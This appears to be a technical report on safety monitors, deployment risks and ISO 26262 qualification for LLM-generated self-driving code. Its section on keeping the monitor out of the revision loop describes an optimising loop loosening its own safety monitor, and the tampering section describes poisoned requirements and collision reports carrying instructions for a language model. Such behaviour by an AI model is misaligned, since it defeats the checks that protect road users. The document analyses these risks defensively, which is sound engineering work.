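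The design was tested on simulated F-16 aircraft flying towards the same point, with a neural-network collision-avoidance system as the fallback. When that system controlled three aircraft directly, two of them passed within 175 feet of each other. With the monitor, the closest distance was 1,602 feet, above the required 1,500. With four aircraft, both versions were safe, but the monitored aircraft made much smaller detours.

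All the aircraft in these tests ran the same system, but a car's plan has to work among drivers who don't use its system, so the monitor needs some assumption about the worst they might do.

### The distance formula of Responsibility-Sensitive Safety

The best-known set of such assumptions is Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS), which Shalev-Shwartz, Shammah and Shashua (2017), in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*, developed at the driving-technology company Mobileye. Its aim is that the car never causes an accident, since no car can rule out being hit. For two cars travelling in the same direction, the minimum safe distance is

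d = v_r ρ + ½ a_acc ρ² + (v_r + ρ a_acc)² / (2 b_own) − v_f² / (2 b_front)

or zero if the result is negative. The terms are:

- v_r, the speed of the rear car, which is the ego vehicle;
- v_f, the speed of the front car;
- ρ, the response time before the rear car starts to brake;
- a_acc, the most the rear car may accelerate during that time;
- b_own, the least braking the rear car will then apply;
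- b_front, the hardest braking expected of the front car.

In this example, two cars are travelling at 30 metres per second, one behind the other. The front car brakes at 8 metres per second squared. The rear car takes 1 second to respond, accelerating at 2 metres per second squared during that time, and then brakes at 4 metres per second squared. During the response, the rear car travels 30 + 1 = 31 metres and reaches 32 metres per second. It then needs 32² / 8 = 128 metres to stop. The front car stops in 30² / 16, or about 56 metres. The safe distance is 31 + 128 − 56, or about 103 metres.

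If the gap falls below the safe distance, the rear car must make what RSS calls a proper response. It may accelerate at no more than a_acc during the response time, and must then brake at b_own or harder until the distance is safe again. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues prove by induction that a car following this rule never hits the one in front, provided the front car stays within its assumed braking limit and doesn't reverse. *Slow Down, Move Over* (2023) repeats the proof for following distances in KeYmaera X, a proof assistant for systems that combine software decisions with continuous motion.

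The result depends heavily on the assumptions:

| Change to the example | Safe distance |
|---|---|
| None | 103 m |
| Response time of 0.5 s | 79 m |
| Own braking of 8 m/s² | 39 m |
| A wet road halves both cars' braking | 175 m |
| The front car could stop instantly | 159 m |

At 103 metres apart, with cars 4.5 metres long, a lane carries about 1,000 cars an hour, compared with 1,700 at a two-second gap. Other drivers will also pull into a gap that long, and each one forces the car to brake again. A builder can shorten the distance by assuming that the front car brakes less hard, but some drivers will brake harder than assumed. If the front car in the example brakes at 10 metres per second squared instead of 8, the rear car can hit it at 9.5 metres a second (34 kilometres an hour) even though it followed the formula. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues sensibly want regulators to set these values,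 because a company that chose its own could make its cars faster and more comfortable by assuming that other drivers behave more gently.

Koopman, Osyk and Weast (2019), in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World*, found that the formula can miss a collision that happens before the cars stop, if the rear car has better brakes. The formula compares only where the two cars stop, and its original proof doesn't cover this case. Suppose the rear car is travelling at 30 metres per second and holds that speed for half a second before braking at 8 metres per second squared, while the front car is travelling at 20 and immediately brakes at 4. The formula requires a gap of 21.25 metres, but the rear car gains 23.5 metres before the speeds match. If the cars start 22 metres apart, they collide even though the gap satisfies the formula.

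Koopman and colleagues also list many factors that affect braking, including slopes, bends, worn tyres and hot brakes. Assuming the worst value for each would produce a car that nobody wants to use. They propose dividing driving conditions into small groups, each with its own strict limits and proof. The remaining risk is that the car applies dry-road limits on ice.

### What the Autoware monitors found

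A monitor can also check whether real software behaves like the model used in a proof. *Verifying Autoware Controller Node by Combining Model Verification and Runtime Monitoring* does this for the part of Autoware that turns a planned path into steering and acceleration.

The proof, again in KeYmaera X, uses a simplified model of a car heading for a point on its path. It shows that the car stays within a set margin of the arc leading to the point and arrives at the right speed, within a tolerance. It also shows that there is always a sequence of commands that gets the car to the point. The monitors check recorded simulator runs of the actual software for three things the proof assumes: a suitable starting state, a feasible target and steering curve, and acceleration within limits.

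The runs covered 163 driving tasks on a map of Shinjuku in Tokyo, in a simple simulator and in a more detailed one called AWSIM. These are the results for short stretches of driving, with a margin of 0.2 metres and a speed tolerance of 0.8 metres a second:

| Outcome | Simple simulator | AWSIM |
|---|---|---|
| Unsuitable starting state | 9.4% | 11.2% |
| All conditions met, point reached | 83.9% | 77.3% |
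| All conditions met, point missed | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| A condition broken, point reached | 1.1% | 1.2% |
| A condition broken, point missed | 5.7% | 10.3% |

Whenever the software met all the conditions, the car reached its point. The proof alone didn't guarantee this, because it only establishes that suitable commands exist, and the software might have chosen others. In 16% to 23% of the stretches, the software didn't meet them all, so the proof didn't apply. The true share is probably higher, since 7 tasks in the simple simulator and 19 in AWSIM failed without producing a log.

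The monitors worked on recordings, so they couldn't intervene. The study is good evidence that Autoware follows a path to within about 0.2 to 0.4 metres, but the proof doesn't cover other vehicles, so the path could still lead into another car. The study leaves collision avoidance to future work.

### How much intervention helps

*AutoAgent0* (2026) measures what happens when a monitor does intervene. Its rule-based verifier scores each path that a neural driving system proposes, using predicted collisions, road boundaries, progress and lane keeping, and rejects any path below a threshold. If it rejects them all, a vision-language model picks one of 15 recovery manoeuvres, such as creeping forward, reversing or passing an obstacle, and the verifier checks that too. These are the results with a driving system called SparseDriveV2 on the Fail2Drive routes in CARLA:

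| Setup | Successful routes | Collisions per route |
|---|---|---|
| Driving system alone | 63.4% | 0.445 |
| With the verifier, braking if it rejects every path | 60.0% | 0.095 |
| With corrected information about the scene as well | 74.0% | 0.050 |
| With recovery manoeuvres as well | 83.4% | 0.145 |
| The same, with exact information from the simulator | 90.3% | 0.110 |

When the verifier could only brake, it prevented nearly four fifths of the collisions, but slightly fewer routes succeeded because the car often stopped and could not get going again. (Similarly, ROSE-Drive's safety filter and extra perception, without its driving skills, gained only two routes out of 62.) Adding recovery manoeuvres got the car moving again but nearly tripled the collisions compared with braking alone.

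The threshold controls the same trade-off between collisions and timeouts. On a sample of 34 routes with the full system, the strictest setting produced no collisions, but 12 routes timed out. The chosen setting had two collisions and two timeouts. A slightly stricter setting had five collisions, though stricter settings should have fewer, so differences of a few collisions in this sample are probably noise.

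The same study tried RSS as an alternative monitor. The success rate fell from 63.8% to 55.6%, although the driving score, which also gives credit for partly completed routes, rose from 66.7 to 69.5. This is a weak test of RSS, because a monitor needs to be able to override the original path, and here its braking took effect only if the resulting path scored higher. In one case, RSS required braking as animals crossed the road, but the original path had the higher score and the car carried on.

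The gains from recovery also depended on pausing the simulator while the vision-language model chose a manoeuvre, which typically took about 4.2 seconds. A real car wouldn't get that pause, and at 10 metres a second it would travel 42 metres in that time unless something else was already braking it.

*Argus* (Wang, Lu and colleagues, 2025) uses a faster fallback with no language model. Its monitor predicts how nearby road users will move over the next three seconds and checks for collisions, missed stop signals and stalling. The fallback plans a path around obstacles and sets its speed with the Intelligent Driver Model. On 220 CARLA routes, it raised the success rate of three neural driving systems from 14–17% to 33–40%, or to 39–52% with exact information about the surroundings.

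The paper's headline figure, a 150% average improvement in driving score, is less impressive than it seems because it averages a 54% gain on those 220 routes with a 247% gain on 20 long routes. Scores on the long routes started below 1 out of 100, and no car completed one without a violation.

Wang and colleagues also give a formal argument that the fallback never runs into the vehicle ahead if perception and dynamics are accurate. Even with exact information, the three systems had about four collisions per kilometre, some of which may have been other drivers' fault. But the fallback's speed formula uses a braking value of 20 metres per second squared, about twice what most cars can achieve, so its following distances would be much too short on a real road.

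### Wrong information misleads the monitor too

A monitor that reads the same table of vehicles as the driving code will miss whatever the table leaves out. If a fallen tree isn't listed, the code will drive the car towards it and the monitor won't intervene.

Wrong estimates are just as dangerous. *Architectural patterns for handling runtime uncertainty of data-driven models in safety-critical perception* (2022) gives the example of a learned model that estimates how much grip the car ahead has. If the estimate is too low, the monitor calculates that the car will take longer to stop and allows a shorter gap. In the RSS example, reducing the front car's assumed braking from 8 to 4 m/s² cuts the required distance from 103 metres to 47.

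One remedy is to give the monitor its own, simpler perception. *Synergistic Simplex* (Bansal, Yeghiazaryan and colleagues, 2026) builds on a classical obstacle detector that uses lidar, which measures distances with laser light. The detector can't identify what an obstacle is, but it is guaranteed to detect any obstacle at distance x whose height is at least kx + b, where k and b depend on the sensor and the algorithm. The guarantee also limits how fast the car can safely drive, because the car must be able to stop within the distance at which detection is guaranteed. With made-up values of k = 0.01 and b = 0.2 metres, the detector is certain to find a half-metre obstacle from 30 metres. A car that starts braking after half a second, at 6 metres per second squared, can stop within that distance only from speeds up to about 58 kilometres an hour.

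Bansal and colleagues also let the safety software use lane positions from an unproved neural network, which safety standards normally forbid. They argue that lane detection and obstacle detection don't use each other's results, so an error in the neural obstacle detector can't affect the safety check through the lane positions.

Separate programs can still fail together if they share hardware. *Certifiable State Integrity Should Be Built from Local Validity, Not Global Scale* (2026) warns that a Simplex arrangement doesn't by itself establish independence, and that engineers must examine shared sensors, power, processors, memory and timing. For example, if a generated driving function goes into an endless loop on the monitor's processor, the monitor may never run. Mehmood and colleagues suggest separate hardware and a time limit, after which the monitor treats the command as missing.

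### When the fallback makes things worse

Sometimes the fallback has no safe action. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues use the example of a car on a busy motorway with others on all sides, which can do nothing to stop one of them from hitting it. The fallback can also lack a safe action because of its interface. If it were limited to ADRD's five actions, it could not slow the car below 72 kilometres an hour, so it needs its own connection to the brakes.

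Hard braking also endangers the people behind. Suppose the monitor raises a false alarm at 30 metres a second and the fallback brakes at 8 metres per second squared. A driver behind who reacts in one second and brakes at 6 needs a gap of 49 metres, and many drivers follow more closely. If the fallback brakes at 4, the same driver needs only about 6 metres. The fallback should therefore brake only as hard as the danger ahead requires. Stopping in a motorway lane creates a new hazard, and in Mehmood and colleagues' example of a safe plan, the car steers to the side of the road before it stops.

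Wang and colleagues counted about 36% of Argus's takeovers as unnecessary and found that about 6% of the violations occurred without a takeover.

Frequent switching between the code and the fallback controller can cause trouble even if both drive sensibly. *Context-dependent Runtime Construction of Safe Regions of Attraction from Design-Time Identification* (2026) mentions this "chattering" as a known weakness of safety filters, which correct individual commands. Near the limit, the code speeds up, the fallback brakes, the gap opens, and the code speeds up again. During a lane change, the car could end up straddling two lanes.

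Argus takes over only when about four of the last five checks predict a collision, and hands back control only after 20 clean checks in a row. In a trial on ten routes, taking over after a single warning caught every dangerous situation, but only 30% of the takeovers were necessary. Waiting for eight warnings in ten checks missed half the dangerous situations.

Waiting for several warnings also means the car travels further before the fallback controller takes over. With camera-based perception, each check took about 0.37 seconds on the researchers' computers. If each check has to finish before the next begins, four take about 1.5 seconds, in which a car at motorway speed travels about 44 metres. The switching condition has to account for that delay.

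### Keeping the monitor out of the revision loop

All of this protection disappears if the coder can edit the monitor. In AutoAgent0, the strictest threshold gave no collisions and a 65% success rate, while a looser one gave two collisions and an 88% success rate. A revision loop that selects for success would therefore loosen the monitor and treat the change as an improvement, even without any intent to cheat.

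The monitor, its thresholds and the fallback should therefore be in files that the loop can't write to, and a person should approve every change to them. They should also be based on the specification rather than on the planner's tactics, so that the monitor doesn't repeat the driving code's mistakes.

Even a monitor that the loop can't edit affects how the loop revises the code. When the fallback prevents a crash, the summariser gets no collision report and the fault stays in the code. Later versions may depend on the fallback, perhaps by driving up to the monitor's limit at full speed every time. A builder can prevent this by reporting each takeover as a failure and by also running every version in simulation with the monitor switched off.

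## Risks of moving the code from the simulator into a vehicle

Even after a generated function passes its final test and has a monitor that can override it, it is still a Python program written for a simulator. Engineers have to connect it to real sensors, translate it for the car's computer and install it alongside other software. Each of these steps can break code that worked before.

### From exact positions to estimates

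*LLM4AD* gives an example of generated code that fails even in a simulator. The passenger tells the car to start driving while another car is standing 6.8 metres ahead. In simplified form, the model's program was:

```python
if car_ahead and gap < 5 and speed_ahead == 0.0:
    stop()
else:
    proceed(speed_limit)
```

Since 6.8 is more than 5, the car sets off towards the stationary one. The program checks the gap only once, before the car starts moving.

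A real car would expose a second fault. In the simulator, a stationary car has a speed of exactly 0.0, but a real sensor only estimates speed and might report 0.03 metres a second. The condition would then be false at any distance, so the car would set off even if it had only 4 metres of clear road ahead.

To find such faults, a builder can take the recorded inputs of the regression set, shift each value by as much as the sensor might be wrong, and list every decision that changes. Some changes are harmless, such as one caused by a measured gap shifting from 5.01 to 4.99 metres. But a difference of 0.03 metres a second in measured speed should never determine whether the vehicle drives at a parked car.

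Real perception systems also lose track of vehicles and confuse them with one another. Suppose the function stores the speed in the first row of its table to detect when the car ahead brakes. That car is travelling at 30 metres per second. A lorry briefly hides it, and the first row now holds another car, travelling at 20. The function calculates that the car ahead slowed by 10 metres per second in one second, and brakes hard for a car that isn't braking. The builder can reproduce this error by deleting vehicles from recorded inputs for a few frames and by swapping rows.

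### Translating the function and meeting deadlines

Control software in cars is mostly written in C or C++, so someone has to translate the Python. The translation can introduce errors even into the car-following rule that has a proof. The rule calculates `math.ceil(closing_speed / 5)` to find how many `SLOWER` commands the car needs. At a closing speed of 16 metres a second, Python gets 3.2 and rounds up to 4. If both numbers are integers in C or C++, the division drops the fraction before the rounding, and the car gets only 3 commands.

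Messages inside a car often carry speeds as whole numbers, and C++ drops the remainder when it divides one whole number by another. It gets 3, and rounding up changes nothing. The car now holds its speed until the gap is down to 30 metres instead of 50. Here is the result from a starting gap of 31 metres, in the same simplified model as before:

| Version | Gap at each second |
|---|---|
| Python | 31, 20, 14, 13 |
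| C++ with whole-number speeds | 31, 15, 4, contact |

The proof still holds for the original rule, but the car runs a different one. Giving both versions the same few million inputs and comparing every output would reveal the difference within minutes.

The other problem is timing. ADRD's function takes under a microsecond on average, but in a car even the slowest decision has to arrive on time. Waymo's *A look under our trunk* (2026) describes the company's in-car computer as built for "deterministic, low-latency performance", where "deterministic" means that the work takes a predictable time.

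Generated code can easily lack this property. A function that compares every vehicle with every other makes 45 comparisons for 10 vehicles and 4,950 for 100. The simulator's table has a fixed number of rows, so no simulated run would reach the second figure, but a crowded junction might. The test is to run the function on the car's own computer with the longest possible table and all the other software running, and record the longest time instead of the average.

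Delays caused problems for the Toyota Corolla in DrivingBench. In an early design, Ramabadran and colleagues had the model send a path for the car to follow. In one run, the car rolled 2.4 metres while the model was planning, and the software then rejected a valid turn because the steering no longer matched the start of the path. In another run, with repeated delays of 400 milliseconds, the controller had no valid plan for 2.7% of its control cycles. The final design gives every command a time limit, after which the car brakes.

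The vehicle needs a rule for what to do when a generated function returns its output late. Braking is a sensible default at walking pace in a car park, but on a motorway the fallback controller should take over. The builder can test this rule by deliberately withholding the function's output at different speeds.

### Sharing the car with other software

Most research systems generate one function and test it alone. In *Automating Automotive Software Development*, Pan, Song and colleagues (2025) consider combining functions harder, because the parts of a car's software depend on each other's signals and timing. In their design, GPT-4o writes each component as a separate Python class with stated inputs and outputs. A conventional program then uses a formal model of the system to generate the code that connects the components, so a language model doesn't have to guess at the connections. They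 demonstrated the design with simple emergency braking in the CARLA simulator, so it has not yet been tested on a real car's mixture of old and new software.

A mismatch between components can be fatal without causing any error message. *LLM-Empowered Functional Safety and Security by Design in Automotive Systems* (Petrovic, Zolfaghari and colleagues, 2026) describes a program that brakes when the lidar reports a pedestrian, installed in a car that detects pedestrians only by camera. The program never receives the lidar message, so it doesn't brake. It would pass a unit test, because the test would supply the message. Only a test of the whole chain, from a dummy pedestrian in front of the camera to pressure in the brakes, would expose the fault.

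Two programs may also try to control the same brakes. Suppose the driving code sends a command to accelerate ten times a second, a separate emergency system sends a command for full braking five times a second, and the brakes act on whichever command came last. If each braking command arrives halfway between two commands from the driving code, it lasts 0.05 seconds before the next one replaces it, so the car brakes only a quarter of the time. An engineer has to decide which program has priority, then make both send their commands at the same time and measure what the brakes do.

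### What has driven a real car

According to *LLM4AD*, Purdue University's Talk2Drive was the first system to use a language model in a real autonomous vehicle, a 2019 Lexus RX450h with computer-controlled steering, throttle and brakes. A person in the car says something like "You are driving too conservatively". GPT-4, running in the cloud, receives this request with information about traffic and weather and returns a few lines of commands for the car to execute.

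Autoware does the driving, and these commands adjust its settings, such as the target speed and how far ahead on its path the car aims when steering. Before the car runs any commands, one check confirms their format is valid, and another blocks unsafe or impossible values, such as a speed above the limit or a move left from the leftmost lane.

Seven drivers tested motorway driving and an intersection at a proving ground in Indiana, and parking in a stadium car park. A person always sat in the driver's seat, ready to take over. The model took roughly 1.2 to 1.8 seconds to respond, which *LLM4AD* describes as acceptable for a change of driving style but entirely unsuitable for emergency braking.

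Drivers took over 56% to 100% less often with Talk2Drive than with a simpler system that reacted to keywords, depending on the situation and how directly they spoke. But they took over when they were dissatisfied, so the takeover rate mostly measures how well the car did what they wanted. A keyword system is also unlikely to respond correctly to an indirect remark like "I'm really in a hurry now".

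The driving scores were nearly all better than those of human drivers, but a better score does not always mean safer driving. When the car was supposed to go through the intersection without yielding, its time to collision was between 0.89 and 1.04 seconds, compared with 1.14 for human drivers. Both were below the researchers' safety threshold of 1.5 seconds. The car still scored about 60 to the humans' 56, because the score also rewards steady speed and gentle acceleration.

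In *I'm Sorry Driver, I'm Afraid I Can't Do That* (2026), Feakins, Habli and colleagues from the University of York and Jaguar Land Rover reran Talk2Drive's software on a laptop, without a car. They spoke 30 commands to each of four models. The longest wait was about 5 seconds for each of GPT-3.5 Turbo, GPT-5.2 and Claude Opus 4.5, and 105 seconds for Gemini 3 Flash Preview, which reasons at length before answering.

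Some answers had more serious problems than being late. When told "Stop here please", GPT-3.5 Turbo said it could not assist with that request. When someone said "Slow down and move to the right lane", the speech recogniser gave Claude an empty text, and the car would have changed to the left lane. Talk2Drive's two checks would presumably allow this, since a left lane change is a valid command whenever there is a left lane. The experiment used 30 commands per model, which is too few to show how often such failures happen.

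Driving code written in advance avoids the delays and refusals. It can still contain a rule based on a misunderstanding, but engineers have time to look for such errors. None of these experiments tested a complete driving function produced by a revision loop on a public road.

### What carmakers say about AI-written code

General Motors (GM) chief executive Mary Barra said on the company's first-quarter 2026 earnings call that AI generates "nearly 90% of the code written by our autonomy team", as reported in *GM's CEO* (South, 2026). The team is developing a system that will let drivers take their eyes off the road. It will first reach customers in 2028, in the Cadillac Escalade IQ.

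South's headline, that humans no longer code self-driving cars, goes well beyond what Barra said. Jalopnik's *Almost 90% Of GM's Next-Gen Super Cruise Code Is AI-Generated* applies the figure to the product, although an autonomy team also writes simulators, test tools and programs for sorting data. We can't tell from Barra's figure how much of the generated code will end up in a car or whether engineers review it. Jalopnik's writer hoped that they do but didn't confirm it.

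GM's code is probably quite different from ADRD's. *Building the driver of the future* (Haq, 2026), written by the head of GM's autonomy work, describes an "AI driving model" trained on millions of miles of real driving. Much of the AI-written code may therefore surround a neural network that makes the driving decisions.

Waymo is building similar tools for its programmers. Its job advert *Senior Software Engineer, DevAI* describes developing teams of agents that help engineers write and test code and find the root causes of problems. Another advert includes bug fixing and help with investigating odd driving behaviour on the road and in simulation, which is close to what ADRD's summariser does. These tools help engineers work faster, but they are not evidence that Waymo releases code without checking it.

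GM answers doubts about its software with testing on a huge scale, and Haq says it can simulate about 100 years of human driving a day. If that means 100 years of nonstop driving at motorway speed, GM could take under five days to cover the 272 million miles needed to match the human death rate. If it means the distance 100 ordinary drivers cover in a year, at 12,000 miles each, it would take more than seven months. Haq acknowledges that no simulation perfectly reproduces real driving, and GM began supervised tests on public roads in March 2026.

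### One fault in every car

Cars with the same software share its faults, whereas one human driver's mistake doesn't make the next driver more likely to repeat it. In December 2023, a Waymo car in Phoenix hit a pickup truck that a tow truck was pulling backwards and at an angle. The tow truck drove on, and a few minutes later a second Waymo car hit the same pickup. The software had wrongly predicted how the pickup would move. Waymo's recall of 444 cars consisted of a software change.

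Carmakers plan to share software on a far larger scale. GM says its eyes-off system will be available "from premium Cadillacs to mainstream Chevys" without being rebuilt for each model. Claims Journal's *GM Targets 'Eyes-Off' Autonomous Driving for Pickups, SUVs* (2026) reports that GM also intends to offer it on its best-selling vehicles. More than 4.5 million GM vehicles can already receive updates over the air, and S&P Global puts the growth at about 2 million a year.

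A fault that is rare enough for a test fleet to miss can be common across customers' cars. Suppose a fault occurs on average once every 10 million kilometres. A hundred test cars, each driving 50,000 kilometres a year, would cover 5 million kilometres in a year and have a 61% chance of missing it. A million customers' cars, each driving 15,000 kilometres a year, would encounter it about 1,500 times a year, or about four times a day.

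Companies usually send each update to a few cars first. This limits the damage from a faulty update but finds only the more frequent faults. A first group of 1,000 cars would take eight months to drive 10 million kilometres, and few companies will wait that long between updates. They also need a quick way to restore the previous version.

### How software faults have reached the road

Another recall involved a fault that extensive testing had missed. In March 2023 a robotaxi from Cruise, then a subsidiary of GM, ran into the back of a San Francisco bus with a flexible joint in the middle. The car's software was predicting the bus's movement from its front section, which the rear section had hidden from view. Cruise recalled 300 cars and corrected the software.

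In both crashes, the vehicle ahead was clearly visible, but the software handled its shape badly. Code like ADRD's could easily have the same weakness, because its table gives each vehicle a single position and velocity, while the two halves of an articulated bus move in different directions as it turns. A builder can test this by entering the bus first as one row and then as two, and checking whether the function keeps its distance from both halves.

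A correction can also miss some cases. In December 2025 Waymo recalled more than 3,000 cars because they could drive past stopped school buses. The school district in Austin, Texas, had reported further violations after Waymo first changed the software, and in January 2026 the National Transportation Safety Board opened its own investigation. The first patch to the car-following rule failed in a similar way, although a real driving system is far more complicated.

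None of these recalls was attributed to AI-written code, so they are evidence about driving software in general. The companies involved had large simulation programmes and experienced safety drivers, so a small team using a revision loop should expect to miss at least as many faults.

### What an update does to earlier evidence

Suppose version 12 of the driving code has passed 50 tests on a track, and version 13 changes one threshold. The 50 passes are evidence about version 12, but if the changed line never runs in 45 of those tests, the builder can reasonably keep those 45 results and repeat only the other five tests.

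ADRD makes this saving difficult because its coder rewrites the whole function every time. It helps to ask for the smallest possible edit, and to run the old and new versions on the same recorded traffic and list the decisions that differ. If a million recorded decisions produce 400 differences, a person can review all 400 and treat any unrelated to the intended change with particular suspicion.

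An update to other software can invalidate the test evidence even if the driving code stays the same. If new perception software reports the distance between the centres of two cars instead of the gap between their bumpers, every gap appears about 4.5 metres longer than it is. The track test records must therefore include the version of everything that provides input to the driving code or carries out its commands.

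The language model may change as well. Feakins and colleagues point out that a carmaker using a general-purpose model has no control over the model's data or training. If the supplier replaces the model, the same tactics and prompts may produce a different program. The team should therefore store the approved code rather than rely on generating it again. Standards and the law also impose duties after an update.

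### More code than people can read

A revision loop produces code much faster than people can review it. In Nouri and colleagues' experiment with GPT-4, a draft, its revision and all the simulations took less than three minutes. At that pace, 40 versions take at most two hours. If each version has 500 lines and a careful reviewer reads 200 lines an hour, reading them all takes 100 hours.

Most of that reading is unnecessary. If the builder accepts only ten of the versions, and each changes 20 lines, the reviewer has to read the original 500 lines and 200 changed ones, which takes three and a half hours. The builder can save the reviewer time by rejecting any revision that changes more lines than its purpose requires. Long programs are still hard to review, because a short change near the top can affect everything below it.

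Reviewers also have to check the code against its requirements. A single car has hundreds of thousands of requirements, according to the survey by Petrovic and colleagues, too many for anyone to remember. Linking each rule in the code to the few requirements it serves makes the check manageable.

Security faults need separate attention because the loop revises code in response to collision reports, and code can be easy to attack even if it never causes a collision in the simulator. The loop may even remove a protection. For example, the first version might reject any reported speed above 100 metres a second. The simulator never supplies such a speed, so the coder might drop the check because it seems useless, and every scenario would still pass. In a real car, a corrupted or forged message could contain such a speed. The regression set should therefore include impossible values, missing fields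 and repeated messages, along with the required response to each.

### When nobody remembers the reason for a rule

The car-following rule requires the car to slow down if the gap is 50 metres or less at a closing speed of 20 metres a second. The 50-metre threshold comes from a calculation in which each `SLOWER` command reduces the car's speed by 5 metres a second. If a later coder simplified the code by replacing the calculation with the number 50, the code would no longer show how the threshold was derived.

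A year later, another team makes braking gentler for passengers, so that each command removes only 2.5 metres a second. The car now needs eight commands instead of four, and the same calculation gives a limit of

2.5 × 8 × 9 / 2 = 90 metres

The engineers would know to change the limit if they had the formula and its assumptions rather than only the number 50, which gives no warning that the limit depends on the brakes.

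Generated code is especially prone to this because no programmer remembers writing it. The model's explanation can't reliably replace that memory, since a model reading old code can give a believable reason that was never the real one. Each threshold should be recorded with the crash that led to it, the calculation behind it and the assumptions it depends on. A program can then flag every rule whose assumptions are changed by an update.

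### Tampering with what the loop reads

A revision loop also gives an attacker new places to interfere. Someone who wants to weaken the driving code doesn't need to edit the code, because the loop writes it from other documents:

- Requirements. If someone changes a minimum time gap from 2 seconds to 0.2, the code, the tests and the proof may all agree with the altered figure.
- Examples. A coder is likely to copy an unsafe habit from sample programs in its prompt.
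- Collision reports. A false report can persuade the summariser that a sound rule caused a crash. Text in a report could also contain instructions that a language model might follow.
- The model. Whoever supplies or retrains it can affect all the code it writes. This can happen by accident too. Feakins and colleagues cite research in which retraining on apparently harmless data had unintended effects on a model's behaviour.

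Petrovic and colleagues propose several checks before any code reaches a car. A language model derives the chain of events from the finished code. As in the earlier hazard-light project, a conventional program checks the order of these events and looks up the signals in a catalogue. It also checks each signal's format and value. One rule about the order of events, for example, permits acceleration only before the camera or lidar detects a pedestrian. A separate check compares the car's planned network with security rules, such as which protocols two components may use to communicate.

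These checks would stop crude tampering, but a careful attacker could get around them. The catalogue permits full throttle, for example. The order check depends on the language model's description of the code, so if that description is wrong, the conventional program may approve a chain of events that the real code doesn't follow. In their workflow, a model also translates written security guidelines into the formal rules, so altering the guidelines could alter the rules. A builder can measure the protection by planting harmful changes in copies of the requirements, reports and code, and counting how many the checks catch.

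Simpler precautions also help. Digital signatures show whether anyone has altered a requirement or an example since a named person approved it. A false collision report is easy to detect if the simulator is repeatable and the loop stores the starting state and code version of each run. The builder reruns the scenario, and if the reported crash doesn't happen, the report should never reach the summariser.

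## Standards, approval and legal responsibility

Before a car with generated driving code goes on sale, its maker has to justify the code to people outside the project. In the European Union, an authority approves each vehicle type before sale. In the United States, the maker certifies its own car, and the federal regulator can force a recall later. In both systems, engineers organise most of the technical evidence according to industry standards. An approval authority or a court will often use these standards to judge whether a company worked carefully, even though they are not laws.

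### Integrity levels in ISO 26262

ISO 26262 is the car industry's main standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems. It covers hazards from malfunctions, such as a program that stops or computes the wrong distance. According to ISO (2026), it doesn't cover "nominal performance", meaning how well a system does its job when nothing has malfunctioned.

The second edition of ISO 26262 is still current in December 2026. ISO last confirmed its part on software, ISO (2018), in 2024. A revised Part 8, which contains the rules on development tools, went to a 12-week ballot on 14 October 2026, so voting is still open. UL Solutions' *What to Expect with Version 3 of ISO 26262* (2024) forecast that the full third edition, with updates for artificial intelligence, would not appear before 2027.

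Work under the standard starts with a hazard analysis. Engineers list the ways a function could misbehave and rate each on three scales: how badly people could be hurt (S0 to S3), how often the car is in a situation where the misbehaviour would matter (E0 to E4), and how hard it would be for the people involved to prevent harm (C0 to C3). The ratings determine an Automotive Safety Integrity Level (ASIL) from A to D. The standard provides a table, but adding the three numbers gives the same result. A total of 7 is level A, 8 is B, 9 is C and 10 is D. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management (QM).

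Here are some illustrative ratings for a car-following function on a motorway:

| Misbehaviour | S | E | C | Level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doesn't slow for a slower car, with a driver watching the road | 3 | 4 | 2 | C |
| Doesn't slow for a slower car, with nobody watching | 3 | 4 | 3 | D |
| Brakes hard for no reason, with a car close behind | 2 | 4 | 3 | C |

The rating does not depend on how likely the code is to be faulty, so a better language model or programmer can't lower the level.

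The level determines how much evidence the company needs and who has to confirm it. At level D, the person who assesses the function's safety must be independent of the department that developed it in management, resources and authority over release. A second language-model agent that reviews the coding agent's work inside the same loop doesn't meet this condition, because the same team set up both agents and decides what to do with their answers.

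Under ISO 26262, engineers can also avoid having to show that a long generated function meets level D. They may divide a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent elements, and one permitted division assigns level D to one element and QM to the other. In a Simplex design, the monitor and fallback controller would then be responsible for never hitting the car ahead, and the generated function would be responsible for comfort and progress. The monitor has to prevent a collision whatever the function returns, so it can't depend on the table of vehicles that the function uses unless that table also meets level D.

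### Classifying the revision loop as a tool

A software tool used to produce driving code can cause a crash even if the tool never runs in the car. The standard concern is that compilers can introduce bugs that are hard to find by testing their output, and coding guidelines do not protect against this (LLVM, 2025). ISO 26262 therefore covers confidence in software tools in clause 11 of Part 8 (ISO, 2018). The clause applies to code generators as well as compilers and test tools (itemis, *Tool Qualification (ISO 26262)*).

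The first step in classifying a tool is to decide whether it could introduce an error or prevent engineers from finding an existing one. Its "tool impact" is TI1 if it couldn't and TI2 if it could. The second step is to rate the confidence that some measure would prevent or detect the error. Analog Devices' *ISO 26262 Essentials* gives three classes: TD1 for high confidence, TD2 for medium and TD3 for everything else. A tool rated TI1 or TD1 gets tool confidence level TCL1 and needs no qualification. For a TI2 tool, TD2 leads to TCL2 and TD3 to TCL3, and both levels require further evidence about the tool.

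Under ISO 26262, ADRD's three agents are all TI2 because each can introduce an error into the driving code. The coder can write 25 where the tactic requires 50, the planner can put the 25 into the tactic, and the summariser can advise either change. In the published system, the only later check is a simulated drive, which misses any fault that no run triggers. Confidence in detecting errors is therefore low (TD3), which puts the agents at TCL3, the level with the strictest tool qualification requirements.

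A builder can change the result by adding checks. The table gives one defensible classification for different arrangements:

| Tool | Possible error | Later check | Level |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coder, followed only by simulation | Slows too late from some gaps | A run that happens to start from one of those gaps | TCL3 |
| Coder, followed by review, static analysis, and a proof or thorough test for each safety requirement | The same | The proof of the distance rule, which covers every gap | TCL1 |
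| Program that translates Python into C++ | Drops a fraction before rounding up | Comparison of both versions on millions of inputs | TCL1 |
| Simulator that provides the final evidence | Reports a pass because it ignores tyre grip | Track tests on a sample of the passes | TCL2 or TCL3 |
| Script that draws charts for a presentation | None that reaches the car | None needed | TCL1 |

Qualifying a language model at TCL3 would be very difficult. According to a table from the compiler maker TASKING, the standard highly recommends two methods at level D, which are validating the tool and using a tool developed according to a safety standard. Validation means showing that the tool meets its own requirements, but a general-purpose model accepts any text and has no precise requirements to test against. The second method is difficult because a carmaker can't show how an outside supplier developed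 the model. The other two methods, a record of successful use and an evaluation of the tool's development process, are only recommended at level D. A record of use is also worth little after the supplier replaces the model.

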